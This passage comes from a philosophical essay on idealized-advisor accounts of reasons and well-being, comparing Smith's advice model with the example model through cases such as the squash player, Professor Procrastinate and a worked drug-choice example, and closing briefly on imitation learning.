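In *The Moral Problem* (1994), in a passage that Sobel quotes, Smith explains the advice model with two possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. The evaluated world is the one in which the person whose reasons are in question must act. The evaluating world is the one in which she is fully rational. In the evaluated world, it is desirable for her to do whatever her fully rational self in the evaluating world would want her to do in the evaluated world. Wants about someone else's situation are ordinary. For example, a strong swimmer may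 want to swim out to an island but want her small son to stay on the beach.

On the example model, A+ forms a want in the evaluating world about what happens in that same world. Calming the squash player therefore improves his judgment but also removes the danger he needs to judge. On the advice model, he still judges calmly, but the situation he judges is the one in which he is furious. Suikkanen observes that making someone fully rational in the evaluating circumstances cannot affect the evaluated ones.

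This is also how the advice model avoids the general argument against the basic equation. That argument showed that the equation is true only if bringing about the circumstances C never changes whether X is F. Suppose the squash player becomes calm and fully rational. The evaluated world is now one in which he is calm, and his idealized self wants him to shake hands there. While he was furious, his idealized self would have wanted him to leave. The advice model correctly implies that he had a reason to leave and now has a reason to shake hands. The basic equation could not allow for this change, because it used the same response in the same circumstances to determine his reasons both before and after he calmed down.

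Because the worlds are separate, the facts that A+ judges don't change when A+ becomes fully informed and rational. But the change in A+ may still affect A+'s judgment, and could make A+ a poor advisor.

The repair also needs a response that a person in one world can direct at another world. Wanting is such a response, but agreeing is not. Nicholas Southwood has defended a theory on which an act is wrong if and only if people who deliberated together with perfect rationality would agree to live by a code forbidding it. Suikkanen objects that such people would never settle disagreements by coercion and would know this, so they would have no use for a rule against it. Because an extra rule makes a code harder to teach, they would leave this one out, so the theory implies that coercion isn't wrong. One repair would have the rational people agree on how we, the actual people, are to live. Southwood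 had already rejected this, because people can only agree on how they themselves will live.

Southwood then suggested that the rational people could agree on how they would live if they were in our imperfect circumstances, but he found a problem with this himself. Most affluent people in the actual world give little to charity, so a code designed for that world would require the wrong amount in a world where everyone is rational. There, the affluent should presumably each give an equal share of what it takes to relieve poverty. Southwood thinks the code would require too little, and Suikkanen thinks it would require too much.

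The difficulty arises because the code is permanently tied to the actual world. The advice model would have the same difficulty unless "A's actual situation" meant the situation of whoever's reasons are in question. Otherwise the model would always use what Tomas+ wants for the Tomas who has never eaten the food with the unique taste, and Tomas would still have a reason to try it after eating it.

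### Railton's earlier version

Railton's 1986 formula already had A+ consider what he would want A to want "were he in the actual condition and circumstances of A". In a remark that Sobel quotes, Railton argues that A should care what A+ wants because advice is bound to carry some weight if it comes from someone who knows more than A and identifies as deeply as possible with A's fate.

However, the clause requires A+ to imagine being in A's place, which can change what A+ wants. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* gives a case from a class discussion. A's strongest desire is never to become stupider than he was, and he would want to die if that happened. Becoming informed and rational need not remove this desire, so A+ may have it too. But if A+ found himself in A's condition, he would have lost his vast powers of thought, so he would want to die. Railton's formula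 then implies that death is good for A, even though A's mind has not declined.

In the same discussion, Liz Harman suggested that A+ should have the desire that A actually has, which is not to become stupider than A. The post's preferred solution is for A+ to suppose that he is, and always has been, in A's condition, and to consider what he wants on that supposition. A+ would use everything he knows while ignoring the fact that he knows it. For example, he could find a subject fascinating and conclude that, supposing he had never heard of it, he ought to take a course in it. A commenter doubted that this was well defined, because A's condition includes not being A+. The reply was that children compartmentalize in this way whenever they play.

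Smith's formula seems to avoid the problem without either repair. A+ wants something for a world in which A has lost none of his intelligence, so A+ does not have to imagine declining to A's condition.

Railton and Smith also differ in what A+ wants from A. Railton's A+ wants A to want something, or to seek it, while Smith's A+ wants A to do something. Sobel points out that A+ may want A to want one thing only because wanting it would bring about something else that A does not intend. Suppose Paulo can't sleep because he is trying so hard to, and would drop off if he tried to stay awake. Paulo+ would want Paulo to want to stay awake. On Railton's formula, staying awake is then good for Paulo, although he needs sleep. Including seeking in the formula doesn't help, because Paulo+ also wants Paulo to try to stay awake.

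Sobel suggests it might be better to ask what kind of life A+ wants A to have. Paulo+ wants Paulo to have a life with more sleep. Smith's formula gives a sensible answer without this change. Paulo+ wants Paulo to try to stay awake but does not want him to succeed, so Paulo has a reason to try and no reason to succeed.

### The earlier cases again

The advice model handles most of the counterexamples to the example model. Tomas+ doesn't want to eat the food himself, but he is glad to know its taste, so he wants Tomas to try it. Greta+ knows that the two wines taste the same to Greta, so she has no reason to want Greta to pay more. The sane version of the man who believes he is James Bond wants his deluded self to see a doctor.

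The wine case remains a problem for the advice model if Greta+ has come to value complexity for its own sake, because she may then want Greta to have the expensive bottle too. Separating Greta's world from Greta+'s leaves Greta's palate as it is, but doesn't limit what Greta+ may want for her.

The model also works when an act would turn out differently for A+. Ines+ knows that Ines would botch the queen sacrifice, so she wants Ines to defend. The idealized self of the man with the headaches wants him to take his sugar pill. The word "advice" is misleading here, because the pill would stop working if A+ explained the recommendation to him. Tubert treats what A+ would advise and what A+ would want A to do as more or less interchangeable. They usually are, but when they differ, as here, the model should use what A+ wants.

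Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, gives an example in which a person can do what his idealized self would do, but only by causing himself pain. A man wants only to have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. He can eat a chocolate or an apple, and the apple will give him more pleasure in the long term, so his idealized self would eat the apple. But the actual man finds the chocolate so tempting that he can choose the apple only through a painful act of self-control, such as pinching himself.

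Suppose the apple is worth ten units of pleasure, the chocolate is worth seven and the pinch subtracts two. His idealized self wants him to pinch himself and eat the apple, for a total of eight. If the pinch subtracts four, the total is only six, so his idealized self wants him to eat the chocolate. On the example model he should eat the apple no matter how much the pinch hurts, because his idealized self isn't tempted by the chocolate and doesn't need the pinch.

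The chocolate case is in one way a better argument than the squash match. Someone could say that the squash player has a reason to shake hands and just can't act on it. But the man with the chocolate is able to eat the apple, and he and his idealized self share an ultimate desire. The two models disagree about him only because self-control takes effort for him.

### Describing acts more finely

One way to develop Johnson's defence of the example model against Smith is to describe acts more specifically. The calm player wants to walk over calmly but does not want to walk over in an uncontrollable rage. Since the actual player can only walk over in a rage, the example model no longer implies that he has a reason to go.

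This removes the wrong answer but doesn't supply the right one. The actual player has a reason to leave the court because he is in a rage. His calm self is not, so the most he can want is to leave if he ever is. Calm people do make such plans for themselves, so a defender could say that this want still belongs to the example model. But it concerns a situation in which he has lost his temper, as the actual player has, and the two players are the same person. The defender has therefore adopted the advice model while still calling it the example model. The same thing happens with the chocolate, because the idealized man has to compare it with an apple and a pinch, a choice only the actual man faces. Putting A+ in a rage would not help either, because he would then no longer be fully rational.

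Besides denying that the advice model is a form of internalism, Johnson argues that Smith's view simply proposes an unambitious conception of practical rationality. Such a conception suggests another way to save the example model, since it might allow a rational person to have a bad temper as long as he manages it well. The squash player's rational self would then be as angry as he is, know this about himself and want to leave. This works for the squash player but not for the man who thinks he is James Bond, because a rational self who kept the delusion would see no need for a doctor. It also doesn't help Tomas, because a Tomas+ who had never experienced the taste would not be fully informed.

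### What Smith now rejects

Thirty years after *The Moral Problem*, Smith thinks much of its argument survives but one important part failed. The book held that something is desirable in itself only if the idealized selves of all people would want it. In a 1995 passage that Hills quotes, Smith even made this agreement part of what it means to be rational. Hills objects that rationality does not even require people to organize their desires under more general ones, a process Smith thought would help produce the agreement. Someone who likes greyhounds, poodles and Chihuahuas may come to like all dogs, but she is not irrational if she doesn't.

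Smith also had to show that idealized people would agree. He expected them to revise their moral beliefs until these fitted together, and their desires to change accordingly. Smith now considers this argument circular. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, based on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Both reason in this way, but Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. To show that one of them started from bad premises, we would already need to know what is desirable, but the agreement of ideal reasoners was meant to establish that. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith attributed such disagreement to group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he admits that he did not show how to identify either without assuming an answer about what is desirable.

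This mistake concerns whether different people's idealized selves would want the same things, while the advice model concerns whose situation those wants are about. Smith still treats the idealized self as an advisor, and offers the chocolate example as a new argument for doing so. But if idealized selves need not agree, what each of them wants may depend partly on the actual person's original desires. This doesn't matter much for the squash player, who presumably has many desires that hitting someone would frustrate. It matters more to a philosopher who wants to show that a cruel man has a reason to stop being cruel, whatever he wants.

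Smith has a new argument for a more limited agreement. He claims that all ideal agents must want everyone to have the capacities to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and must want not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities. Moral reasons rest on these shared wants, and he now allows people's other reasons to differ. He also supposes that ideal agents live only among other ideal agents, which makes the advice model even more important. People who lived among ideal agents would not need to lock their doors against thieves, so on the example model nobody in the actual world would have a reason to lock theirs.

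## What the advisor takes as given, and whether the advisor's attitudes can be trusted

On the advice model, A+ has to allow for A's bad temper, poor memory and weak will, as the calm squash player does when he wants his furious self to leave the court. But A+ can't take everything about A as given, because that would include whatever A is about to do, leaving nothing to advise him about. If A+ ignores all of A's failings, he is imagining someone like himself in A's place, as on the example model. Smith's formula leaves open which facts about A the advisor should take as given.

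### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what to take as given, though mostly about duty rather than advice. In the standard case, a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper that she will soon give as a job talk. If he agrees and writes the review, she gets a first-rate job offer. If he declines, she gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If he agrees and doesn't write it, she gets no offer. He is able to write the review, but if he agreed, he would freely fail to write it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original case to Holly Smith in 1978. Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986) gave it its best-known treatment.

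Actualists and possibilists both accept that the man asked to write the review could write it, but wouldn't if he agreed to. Actualists hold that whether he ought to agree depends on what would happen if he did, so he ought to decline. Possibilists hold that he ought to do whatever belongs to the best course of action open to him over the rest of his life, which includes agreeing.

The same question arises when nobody else's interests are at stake. In a case from Christopher Woodard, a nervous flyer would be best off buying a plane ticket and boarding, but if she bought the ticket she would not board. Woodard finds it hard to believe that the fact that she would not board has no bearing on whether she should buy the ticket. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, replies that the answer depends on what she can control, and she can control whether she boards.

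Advice seems to favour the actualist, since a friend who knew the professor well would tell him to decline. Possibilists such as Fred Feldman agree that the friend would say this, but deny that it shows what the professor ought to do. Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. Hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, so we should tell him to turn left, although he ought to turn right. This is a good reply about spoken advice, because giving advice has consequences of its own. It doesn't help with A+, who never speaks to A but only wants him to act in certain ways, since anyone who cares about the hundreds of lives wants the child to turn right, even while telling him to turn left.

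What A+ wants the professor to do depends on which options A+ compares. The blog post *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes a passage in which Jackson and Pargetter distinguish evaluating options from choosing which options to evaluate. If the options are agreeing and declining, A+ prefers that the professor decline. If one of the options is agreeing and then writing the review, A+ prefers that. Jackson and Pargetter accept both results, so on their view the professor ought to decline, and he also ought to agree and write the review.

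The professor can't say no to the student and also say yes and write. Jackson and Pargetter's defence, quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that he ought to say no only because he would not write if he said yes. If he did say yes and write, that reason would no longer hold, and he would have no duty to say no. So he can do everything he ought to, which Jackson and Pargetter think any ethical theory must allow. The defence may be enough for a theory of duty, but A+ has given the professor two conflicting answers, and he still has to give the student one.

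### A smoker who will probably relapse

Suppose Marek smokes twenty cigarettes a day and could either stop completely or cut down to five. Stopping for good would be best. He could keep to five a day without much trouble. If he tried to stop, he would probably be back to twenty within a month, and too discouraged to cut down.

A possibilist advisor wants Marek to stop because he is able to stop for good, even if he is likely to relapse. An actualist advisor wants him to follow whichever plan would turn out better. If he would in fact relapse, that plan is cutting down.

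The possibilist can add that if Marek is going to relapse after stopping, he should cut down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this as the usual reply to the complaint that possibilism can require someone to take the first step towards the worst outcome. The reply brings the possibilist's practical advice close to the actualist's. Timmerman, who defends a hybrid of the two views, calls this conditional advice the "practical ought". It takes a person's shortcomings into account, so what she practically ought to do can be something wrong that stops her from doing something worse later.

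Actualist advice is not always more lenient. Suppose stopping for good is worth 10 to Marek, a steady five a day is worth 4, and a failed attempt to stop is worth −2. If he has a 30 per cent chance of success, trying to stop has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−2) = 1.6, so he should cut down. But if a failed attempt would only delay his cutting down by a month, and so is worth 3, the expected value of trying rises to 5.1, and he should try to stop even though he will probably fail.

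These sums treat the relapse as a matter of chance, which is awkward if the advisor is fully informed. Actualists and possibilists usually write as if there is a fact about what a person would freely do in any situation. If there is, Marek+ knows whether Marek would relapse and does not need the 30 per cent figure. *Probabilism* instead offers a solution on which the future is open when people act freely. On that view, even a fully informed advisor might know only the chances, and these sums would be the right basis for advice.

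Holly Smith's later account of ability suggests a better way to decide what the advisor takes as given. On this account, a person is able now to do something later only if he would do it if he now wanted to. Marek may be unable to stop for good just by resolving to, but able to if he also throws away his cigarettes and asks his sister to check on him. If some plan he could adopt today would succeed, Marek+ wants him to adopt it. Otherwise, Marek+ takes the relapse as given. Similarly, the idealized self of Smith's man with the chocolate takes the temptation as given but still expects him to pinch himself if the pinch is worth it.

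This view still accommodates some weaknesses that a person could overcome. Someone who will lie to his sister tomorrow, whatever he resolves today, should stay away from her birthday party, though he could go and tell the truth. Some people will think that too indulgent, but the dispute is about which facts the advice should take into account, not about the conditional fallacy, and it would arise even if idealizing Marek had no effect on what he wants. The fallacy returns only if the theorist ignores what A cannot do as well as what A will not do, and so gives Ines the chess player advice that only Ines+ could follow.

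### A life that seems not worth living

Even when A+ has the right facts about A, he judges them with his own attitudes, and the idealization may have produced those attitudes. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, worries that A+ might think A's limited life is not worth living. Suppose Ruth enjoys her garden, her friends and her job in a shop. Ruth+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination. Many people say they would rather die than live with severe dementia, and Ruth+ might feel the same way about having a mind like Ruth's. If Ruth+ wants Ruth to die, the advice model implies that Ruth has a reason to die.

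This is the conditional fallacy, because idealizing Ruth has produced a want that doesn't correspond to anything Ruth has reason to do. Separating the two worlds doesn't prevent it, because Ruth+ is looking at the right world and dislikes what she sees. The case also differs from that of the man who would rather die than become stupider, because Ruth didn't have a low opinion of lives like hers until she became Ruth+.

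One reply is that Ruth+ must also care about Ruth. Railton's remark that A+ identifies with A's fate suggests something similar. But if caring about Ruth means wanting what is good for her, the definition of her good is circular. We can avoid the circle by describing the attitude psychologically, without assuming anything about what is good for Ruth. Ruth+ could feel about Ruth as people ordinarily feel about their own future, dreading her pain and looking forward to her pleasures.

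This requirement doesn't rule out the unwelcome advice either. People who love a dying relative sometimes hope, for the relative's sake, that death will come soon, and Ruth+ might pity Ruth in the same way. The requirement excludes contempt and indifference, but the problem here is what Ruth+ thinks a life needs to be worth living.

Requiring A+ to care about A does help with a different problem. Information might make A+ so generous that he wants A to give away everything he owns. That might be admirable, but it would not be good for A. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, observes that theories of a person's good have usually counted only some of the wants of A+, partly for this reason, and that it has proved hard to say which. An obvious proposal is to count only the wants that A+ has for A's own sake. Theories of reasons have less need of this restriction, because not all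 of a person's reasons concern his own good.

The theorist also has to explain why A+ should care, beyond saying that the theory gives bad results otherwise. Sobel defends idealization against the charge that theorists rig it to produce the answers they already want. He argues that idealization is meant to give A+ a more accurate understanding of what each option would be like. Someone testing which ice cream a person likes best will make sure that the taste of toothpaste has gone, and can do so without knowing which flavour the person will prefer. Caring about Ruth doesn't obviously make anyone's understanding of her life more accurate, so this defence doesn't explain why A+ should care.

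The defence does help Ruth in another way. If Ruth+ thinks of Ruth's life as a terrible loss, she is comparing it with her own, although Ruth has not lost anything. The comparison distorts her view much as the toothpaste distorts the taste of the ice cream. The theorist can insist that Ruth+ consider what Ruth's life is like for Ruth, without assuming that it is good.

But Ruth+ might fully understand how contented Ruth is and still think that kind of contentment is worth nothing. Sidgwick wanted his definition to allow such judgments, including the judgment against the life of the contented pig. A theorist who agrees with him can't dismiss Ruth+ just because Ruth is happy. The theorist would need to explain why the informed man is right about the pig and Ruth+ is wrong about Ruth, and that seems hard to do without saying something about what makes a life good.

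### Whether Railton needs A+

The theorist could exclude new attitudes by having A+ want only what would best fulfil A's ultimate desires, the ones A does not have for the sake of anything else. Richard Chappell asks in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* why, in that case, Railton appeals to A+ at all. On Chappell's reading, Railton gives A+ full information and perfect reasoning about means, neither of which would lead A+ to revise an ultimate end. Railton could simply have said that A's interests lie in whatever would best fulfil A's ultimate desires. If A+ ever wanted anything else for A, that would be a sign that the idealization had gone wrong.

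A commenter replied that a lot of new information might well change a person's ultimate desires, and Chappell said that Railton had told him much the same. Chappell was not satisfied with this reply, and he imagines a case where learning all the facts about snails somehow makes people want to count blades of grass, for no further reason. He sees this as a bug in their psychology. The facts have caused the desire without justifying it, so it has no authority.

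The commenter suggested that a defender of Railton could accept that counting grass would then be good for people but doubt that anyone is really like that. He also suggested that A+ would know where the desire came from and might have other desires that opposed it. This second suggestion is plausible, but it depends on A+ still disliking desires with such odd origins, and the information might have changed that dislike too.

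Railton's formula avoids the fallacy if A+ has no new ultimate desires, but then A's own desires and the facts are enough without A+. If A+ can acquire new ultimate desires, he may be a better guide than A's present desires, as an idealized self would be for a woman who has never heard music. But he may also want A to count blades of grass, and the formula doesn't distinguish these cases.

### Whether A+ has authority over A

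Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that A+'s wanting something would make it good for A, even if A+ wanted only sensible things. She argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and that a person may not care about what her Ideal Advisor wants. Murphy compares this to an objection to Rawls's theory of justice, that it is unclear why agreements among imaginary people should bind real ones.

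Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, describes a woman who freely tells her friends what is wrong with them. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how this makes them feel. If the woman has no empathy herself, the advisor's wishes may not appeal to her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate. Such a person need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self obsessed with chocolate wants her to.

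The advice model can handle the pie case, because an advisor who knows that the woman hates chocolate has no reason to want her to eat it. The case of the friends is harder, because the advisor wants the woman to be kinder out of sympathy for them, and the woman can't share that sympathy. The objection depends on Rosati's claim that nothing can be good for a person unless she is able to care about it. If that is true, the idealization has produced a spurious want, and this is the conditional fallacy again. But a theorist can reject the claim and hold that kindness would be good for the woman anyway, in which case the advisor is right.

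Rosati also objects that a full-information account identifies a person with her present motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are among her motives. This helps if the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, since the advisor can then appeal to that wish, but not if she is content as she is.

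Rosati's other main argument is that the idea of such an advisor is incoherent. People imagine a "birds-eye point of view" from which they could survey all their possible lives. It is easy to imagine comparing liquorice and peach ice cream this way, because a person's tastes are the same whichever one they eat. But to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, or a life of determined obtuseness, a normal person would already have to be a certain sort of person. In Norlin's summary, an advisor who could appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

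If that is right, A+ is not an improved version of A, and it is unclear why A should listen to A+. In *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Baker gives the example of a customer who reasonably wants a car dealer to lower the price, while knowing that in the dealer's position she would have no reason to lower it. What one person wants another to do has some significance, but not the kind that a theory of reasons needs.

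Rosati's objection is separate from the conditional fallacy, because she doubts that anyone could undergo the idealization at all. Norlin thinks she shows only that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to vexing problems. He also notes that her arguments apply to accounts on which a person knows everything about their options. An account that required only what the person is capable of knowing might escape those arguments. Rosati's own proposal also gives weight to what a person would care about in ordinary good conditions.

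### An advisor who knows everything

Baker's main argument is that no agent could be both omniscient and perfectly rational. It has three premises.

1. If someone is certain that she will do something, and her certainty doesn't come from her own deliberation, she cannot rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
2. A perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about some possible action.
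3. An omniscient agent is certain, on grounds other than her own deliberation, about everything she will do.

The qualification about grounds is needed because people often know what they will do from having decided to do it, and that knowledge is harmless. But an omniscient agent would also know it from the state of her brain and the laws of nature. Certainty matters too. A writer may have excellent evidence that he won't finish a paper without a deadline, but it still makes sense for him to think about whether to finish it, since he might this time. Marek can think about giving up smoking in the same way.

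Baker argues that an omniscient agent's knowledge of what she will do makes it inevitable, against the objection that knowing what someone will do doesn't have this effect. Suppose she will mow the lawn. She is certain of this, and no further evidence or reflection could rationally change her mind. She also knows that she will mow it only if she decides to. She can't rationally decide against mowing while she is certain that she will mow, and a perfectly rational agent can't choose to be irrational. So deciding otherwise is not in her power.

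The advice model seems to offer a way out, because A+ has to think about what A should do and could remain ignorant of his own future. Baker answers that A+ must know what A would do in every possible circumstance, including the one in which A becomes ideal, which is the same as knowing what A+ would do. Suppose the only way to defeat an army of demons is to drink a potion that makes the drinker ideal. If A+ doesn't know whether the ideal drinker would fight the demons or join them, he can't have a preference about whether A should drink it.

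We could also make A+ slightly less than perfect by limiting his knowledge, removing his ability to deliberate, or letting him deliberate while ignoring what he knows. Baker objects that these three versions of A+ might give A different advice, and that we have no clear way to decide which is least irrational.

Baker's objection is that two parts of the idealization conflict with each other, whatever the idealization does to A's wants. So, like Rosati's argument about incoherence, it differs from the conditional fallacy. Baker aims it at theories like Smith's that try to explain all practical reasons, and leaves open whether it works against Railton's account of a person's good.

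The advice model may have a better defence than the one Baker considers. It requires A+ to want something for A, not to decide what to do himself, and certainty doesn't prevent wanting. A mother can be sure that her daughter will pass an exam and still want her to. Baker would answer that A+'s wants must also be rational, and that on Smith's earlier view a want is rational only if it would survive well-informed critical reflection. He argues that such reflection is largely deliberation about what to be moved by. A theorist could instead follow Brandt and require only that a want survive full information. Baker concedes that this might escape his argument, but information would then change people's wants without giving them reasons to change, as the facts about snails do in Chappell's example.

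## When the person needs to find something out: an example with numbers

Full information most obviously removes the want for information. Robertson describes a man who has a reason to go to the library because there is something he doesn't know. His idealized self already knows whatever he could learn there, so on the example model the man has no reason to go.

The advice model corrects this if the ignorant man wants the knowledge for its own sake. Suppose he is curious about the history of his street. Only learning about it will satisfy him, so his idealized self wants him to go to the library and read. Sobel has in mind this kind of information, which it is "intrinsically in our interest" to gain. But people mostly look things up to decide what to do, and an advisor who already knows what they should do may want them to skip the library and do it.

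### Two conditions and three drugs

Frank Jackson published the best-known case of choosing without a crucial fact in 1991, and Kiesewetter (2011) quotes it in full in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. One drug will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. Of two other drugs, one would cure John and the other would kill him, and Jill can't tell which is which. Michael Zimmerman later assigned values to the outcomes, which Holly Smith (2011) reproduces in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*. A cure is worth 50, a partial cure 40 and death −100, so each of the two risky drugs has an expected value of −25. Clearly Jill should prescribe the drug that offers partial relief, although she knows it is not the best of the three.

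Suppose that, unlike Jill, a patient called Karim can find out more. He has one of two conditions, and on his evidence they are equally likely. Drug A cures the first condition and does nothing for the second. Drug B does the reverse. Drug C helps a good deal with either. Karim can also take a test that identifies his condition, and then take the drug that cures it, but taking the test lowers the value of the outcome by 10. The values below run from 0 for no improvement to 100 for a cure, and they already account for his dislike of risk.

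| Option | First condition | Second condition | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Drug B | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Drug C | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Test, then the matching drug | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Karim should take the test. If there were no test, he should take drug C.

Suppose Karim has the first condition. Karim+ knows this and would take drug A if he were treating himself. The test would teach him nothing and leave him 10 worse off, and drug C would leave him 30 worse off. If the condition were the second, he would take drug B. Either way, Karim+ wants neither the test nor drug C, so the example model implies that Karim has no reason to choose either of the two sensible options.

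On the advice model, we ask what Karim+ wants Karim to do, given that Karim doesn't know his condition. Karim+ compares 100 with 90 and still wants Karim to skip the test and take drug A. The squash player's temper and the chess player's limited foresight mattered to their advisors because they changed how an act would turn out. Karim's ignorance doesn't change how drug A will turn out, since the drug works just as well on someone who doesn't know why he is taking it.

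Karim can follow this advice even though he doesn't know which drug is the right one. He can take drug A as easily as drug C, and he would if he wanted to. Without the test, he can't carry out the plan of taking whichever drug matches his condition. Karim+ doesn't need that plan, because he knows which drug it would lead to.

### Advice from someone who knows

This would be good advice if someone could give it. Kiesewetter imagines that a third person, who knows which drug will cure John, comes into Jill's surgery. This person would naturally tell Jill that she ought to give John that drug, and that seems to be the only good advice available. A doctor who knew that Karim had the first condition should likewise tell him to take drug A, and Karim would be wasting money if he then paid for the test.

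According to Kiesewetter, what a person ought to do at a given time depends on the evidence available to her then. By the time Jill acts, the adviser will have told her about the drug, so he is correct when he tells her she ought to give it. This view also explains why she should ask before deciding. If she knows that someone in the room has the answer, she shouldn't yet conclude that she ought to give the safe drug.

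What Jill ought to do changes if the knowledge can't reach her. If the adviser is out of earshot, Kiesewetter thinks she ought to give the safe drug, and that the adviser should agree on reflection, however much he regrets it. The same holds if she hears him but has good grounds for distrusting him. But if her distrust is unreasonable, his word is part of her evidence and she ought to do as he says.

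Karim+ is imaginary, so he is always out of earshot. On Kiesewetter's view Karim therefore ought to take the test, whatever Karim+ wants.

A defender of the advice model can answer with Sobel's distinction between reasons and rationality. On this reply, Karim has most reason to take drug A, but it is rational for him to take the test because he doesn't know his condition. The reply has some merit, since Karim would have ended up 10 better off by taking drug A on a whim than by testing.

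But such a reason can't guide him. Kiesewetter makes this objection to philosophers who hold that what a person ought to do depends on all the facts, known or not. Jill knows that the safe drug is not what she ought to give in that sense. If she sets out to do what she ought, she has to rule out the safe drug and risk John's life to clear up his skin. Karim is in a similar position, since he can work out that Karim+ wants him to take neither the test nor drug C. If he tried to do as Karim+ wished, he would rule out his two best options and then have to guess between the other two.

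A computer program designed to recommend whatever Karim+ would choose would do no better. With only Karim's evidence, it would put the probability that Karim+ would choose drug A at 50 per cent, drug B at 50 per cent and the test at zero. These probabilities would be right, but following the program's guess would be worth only 50. If the program had better evidence and guessed correctly with probability *q*, following it would be worth 100*q*, which is more than drug C only if *q* is above 0.7 and more than the test only if *q* is above 0.9. Following a program that was right four times in five would be worth 80, still less than the test.

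### What to do with Karim's evidence

We get the right answer by asking what Karim+ would want done by someone with Karim's evidence. Suppose Karim+ has to give the same instruction to a hundred patients with that evidence, fifty with each condition. If he tells them to take drug A, he cures fifty and does nothing for the others, for an average of 50. Drug C gives an average of 70 and the test gives 90, so he wants them to take the test.

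This answer changes with the cost of the test, as it should. If the test costs *c*, testing is worth 100 − *c* and drug C is worth 70, so testing stops being the best option once *c* exceeds 30. The answer also changes with the evidence. If Karim's symptoms made the first condition 85 per cent likely, drug A would be worth 85, so a test costing 10 would still be worthwhile, but one costing 20 would not. At 95 per cent, even a test costing 10 would not be worthwhile.

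None of this makes any difference on the example model or the advice model. If Karim has the first condition, Karim+ takes drug A and wants Karim to take it, whether the test costs 1 or 1,000 and however likely Karim thinks the condition is. So we could know both of these wants and still not know whether the test was worth its cost.

### How much idealization remains

Karim+ now has to set aside what he knows about Karim's condition, but he still contributes the arithmetic and the list of values. The list helps because Karim+ knows what partial relief on drug C would be like, and Karim may have no clear idea.

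That second contribution brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. Suppose Karim could try drug C for a week before committing himself. Karim+ already knows how the week would feel, so he sees no point in the trial unless he sets aside that knowledge as well. Karim may likewise have a reason to find out anything else that Karim+ knows and he doesn't, and a theorist who lets Karim+ use that knowledge will miss the reason.

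The same difficulty arises when a person has all the evidence but still has to reason from it. Suppose Ines is playing chess and must choose between two moves, one of which wins. She could work out which by using ten minutes of her remaining time. Ines+ has the same evidence but sees the winning move at once, so she wants Ines to play it immediately. To get the sensible answer, which is to stop and think, we must ask what Ines+ would want done by someone with Ines's evidence and reasoning ability.

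Robertson suggests a way to avoid asking the advisor to ignore what he knows. She is not sure why Sobel assumes that an ideal advisor must be fully informed, when being relevantly informed might be enough. In the library case, the advisor might need to know only that the man is ignorant, and she thinks an advisor could sometimes recognize this while sharing the ignorance. People often give each other this kind of advice. For example, a friend can tell Karim to get tested without knowing what is wrong with him.

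The suggestion gives the right answer for Karim, but the theorist still has to say which information is relevant. Karim's condition is surely relevant to which drug he should take, and the only apparent reason to keep it from the advisor is that we want the advisor to recommend the test.

The suggestion also works better for ignorance than for error. An advisor can know that Karim is ignorant of his condition without knowing the condition himself. But to know that Williams's drinker is wrong about the bottle, an advisor has to know that it doesn't contain gin. If the advisor has only the drinker's evidence, and the bottle looks like any other gin bottle, he will want the drinker to mix its contents with tonic. The drinker may be behaving sensibly if he does, but full-information accounts were supposed to explain why drinking petrol is still bad for him. We seem to need a well-informed advisor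 to say what would be good for someone and a less informed one to say what he should do.

Holly Smith gives a reason to doubt that it's enough to limit the advisor to the person's evidence. She criticizes Zimmerman, who uses Jill's case to argue that people ought to do whatever has the greatest expected value on their evidence. His argument relies on the principle that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. Jill would conscientiously choose the safe drug, knowing that it isn't the best one, so he concludes that choosing something less than the best can't be wrong.

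Holly Smith applies the same reasoning to a doctor called Harry, whose patient has a moderately serious tremor. Harry can do nothing or prescribe one of two treatments. He knows the possible outcomes but has no idea how likely they are. At worst, the patient would lose the use of her right foot if he does nothing (−30 on Smith's scale), or the use of a hand if he prescribes either treatment (−110 for one and −160 for the other). A reliable senior colleague tells Harry, without giving the probabilities, that doing nothing does not have the greatest expected value. Smith thinks that a conscientious doctor would still do nothing, because he would not risk the patient's hands. Zimmerman's reasoning would then imply that Harry ought to minimize the worst possible loss, and that expected value was the wrong standard.

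She calls this a wild conclusion, since someone could repeat the argument for a standard that required even less information. She infers that the argument can't show that any single standard is correct. Her objection also bears on Kiesewetter's argument from guidance, because a standard based on a person's evidence can also be too hard for that person to apply. For example, a theorist might limit Karim+ to Karim's evidence because Karim can't use the advice model's answer, but a patient who can't do the sums couldn't apply the evidence-based standard either.

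### Learners that copy a better-informed expert

Engineers have run into a version of this problem in imitation learning, where a program called the student learns to act by copying the choices of an expert, called the teacher. The teacher is often another program with information the student will never have, such as a complete map of a building. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) gives an example in which a person steers around an obstacle that a robot can't perceive, and the robot learns to make the same detour when there is no obstacle.

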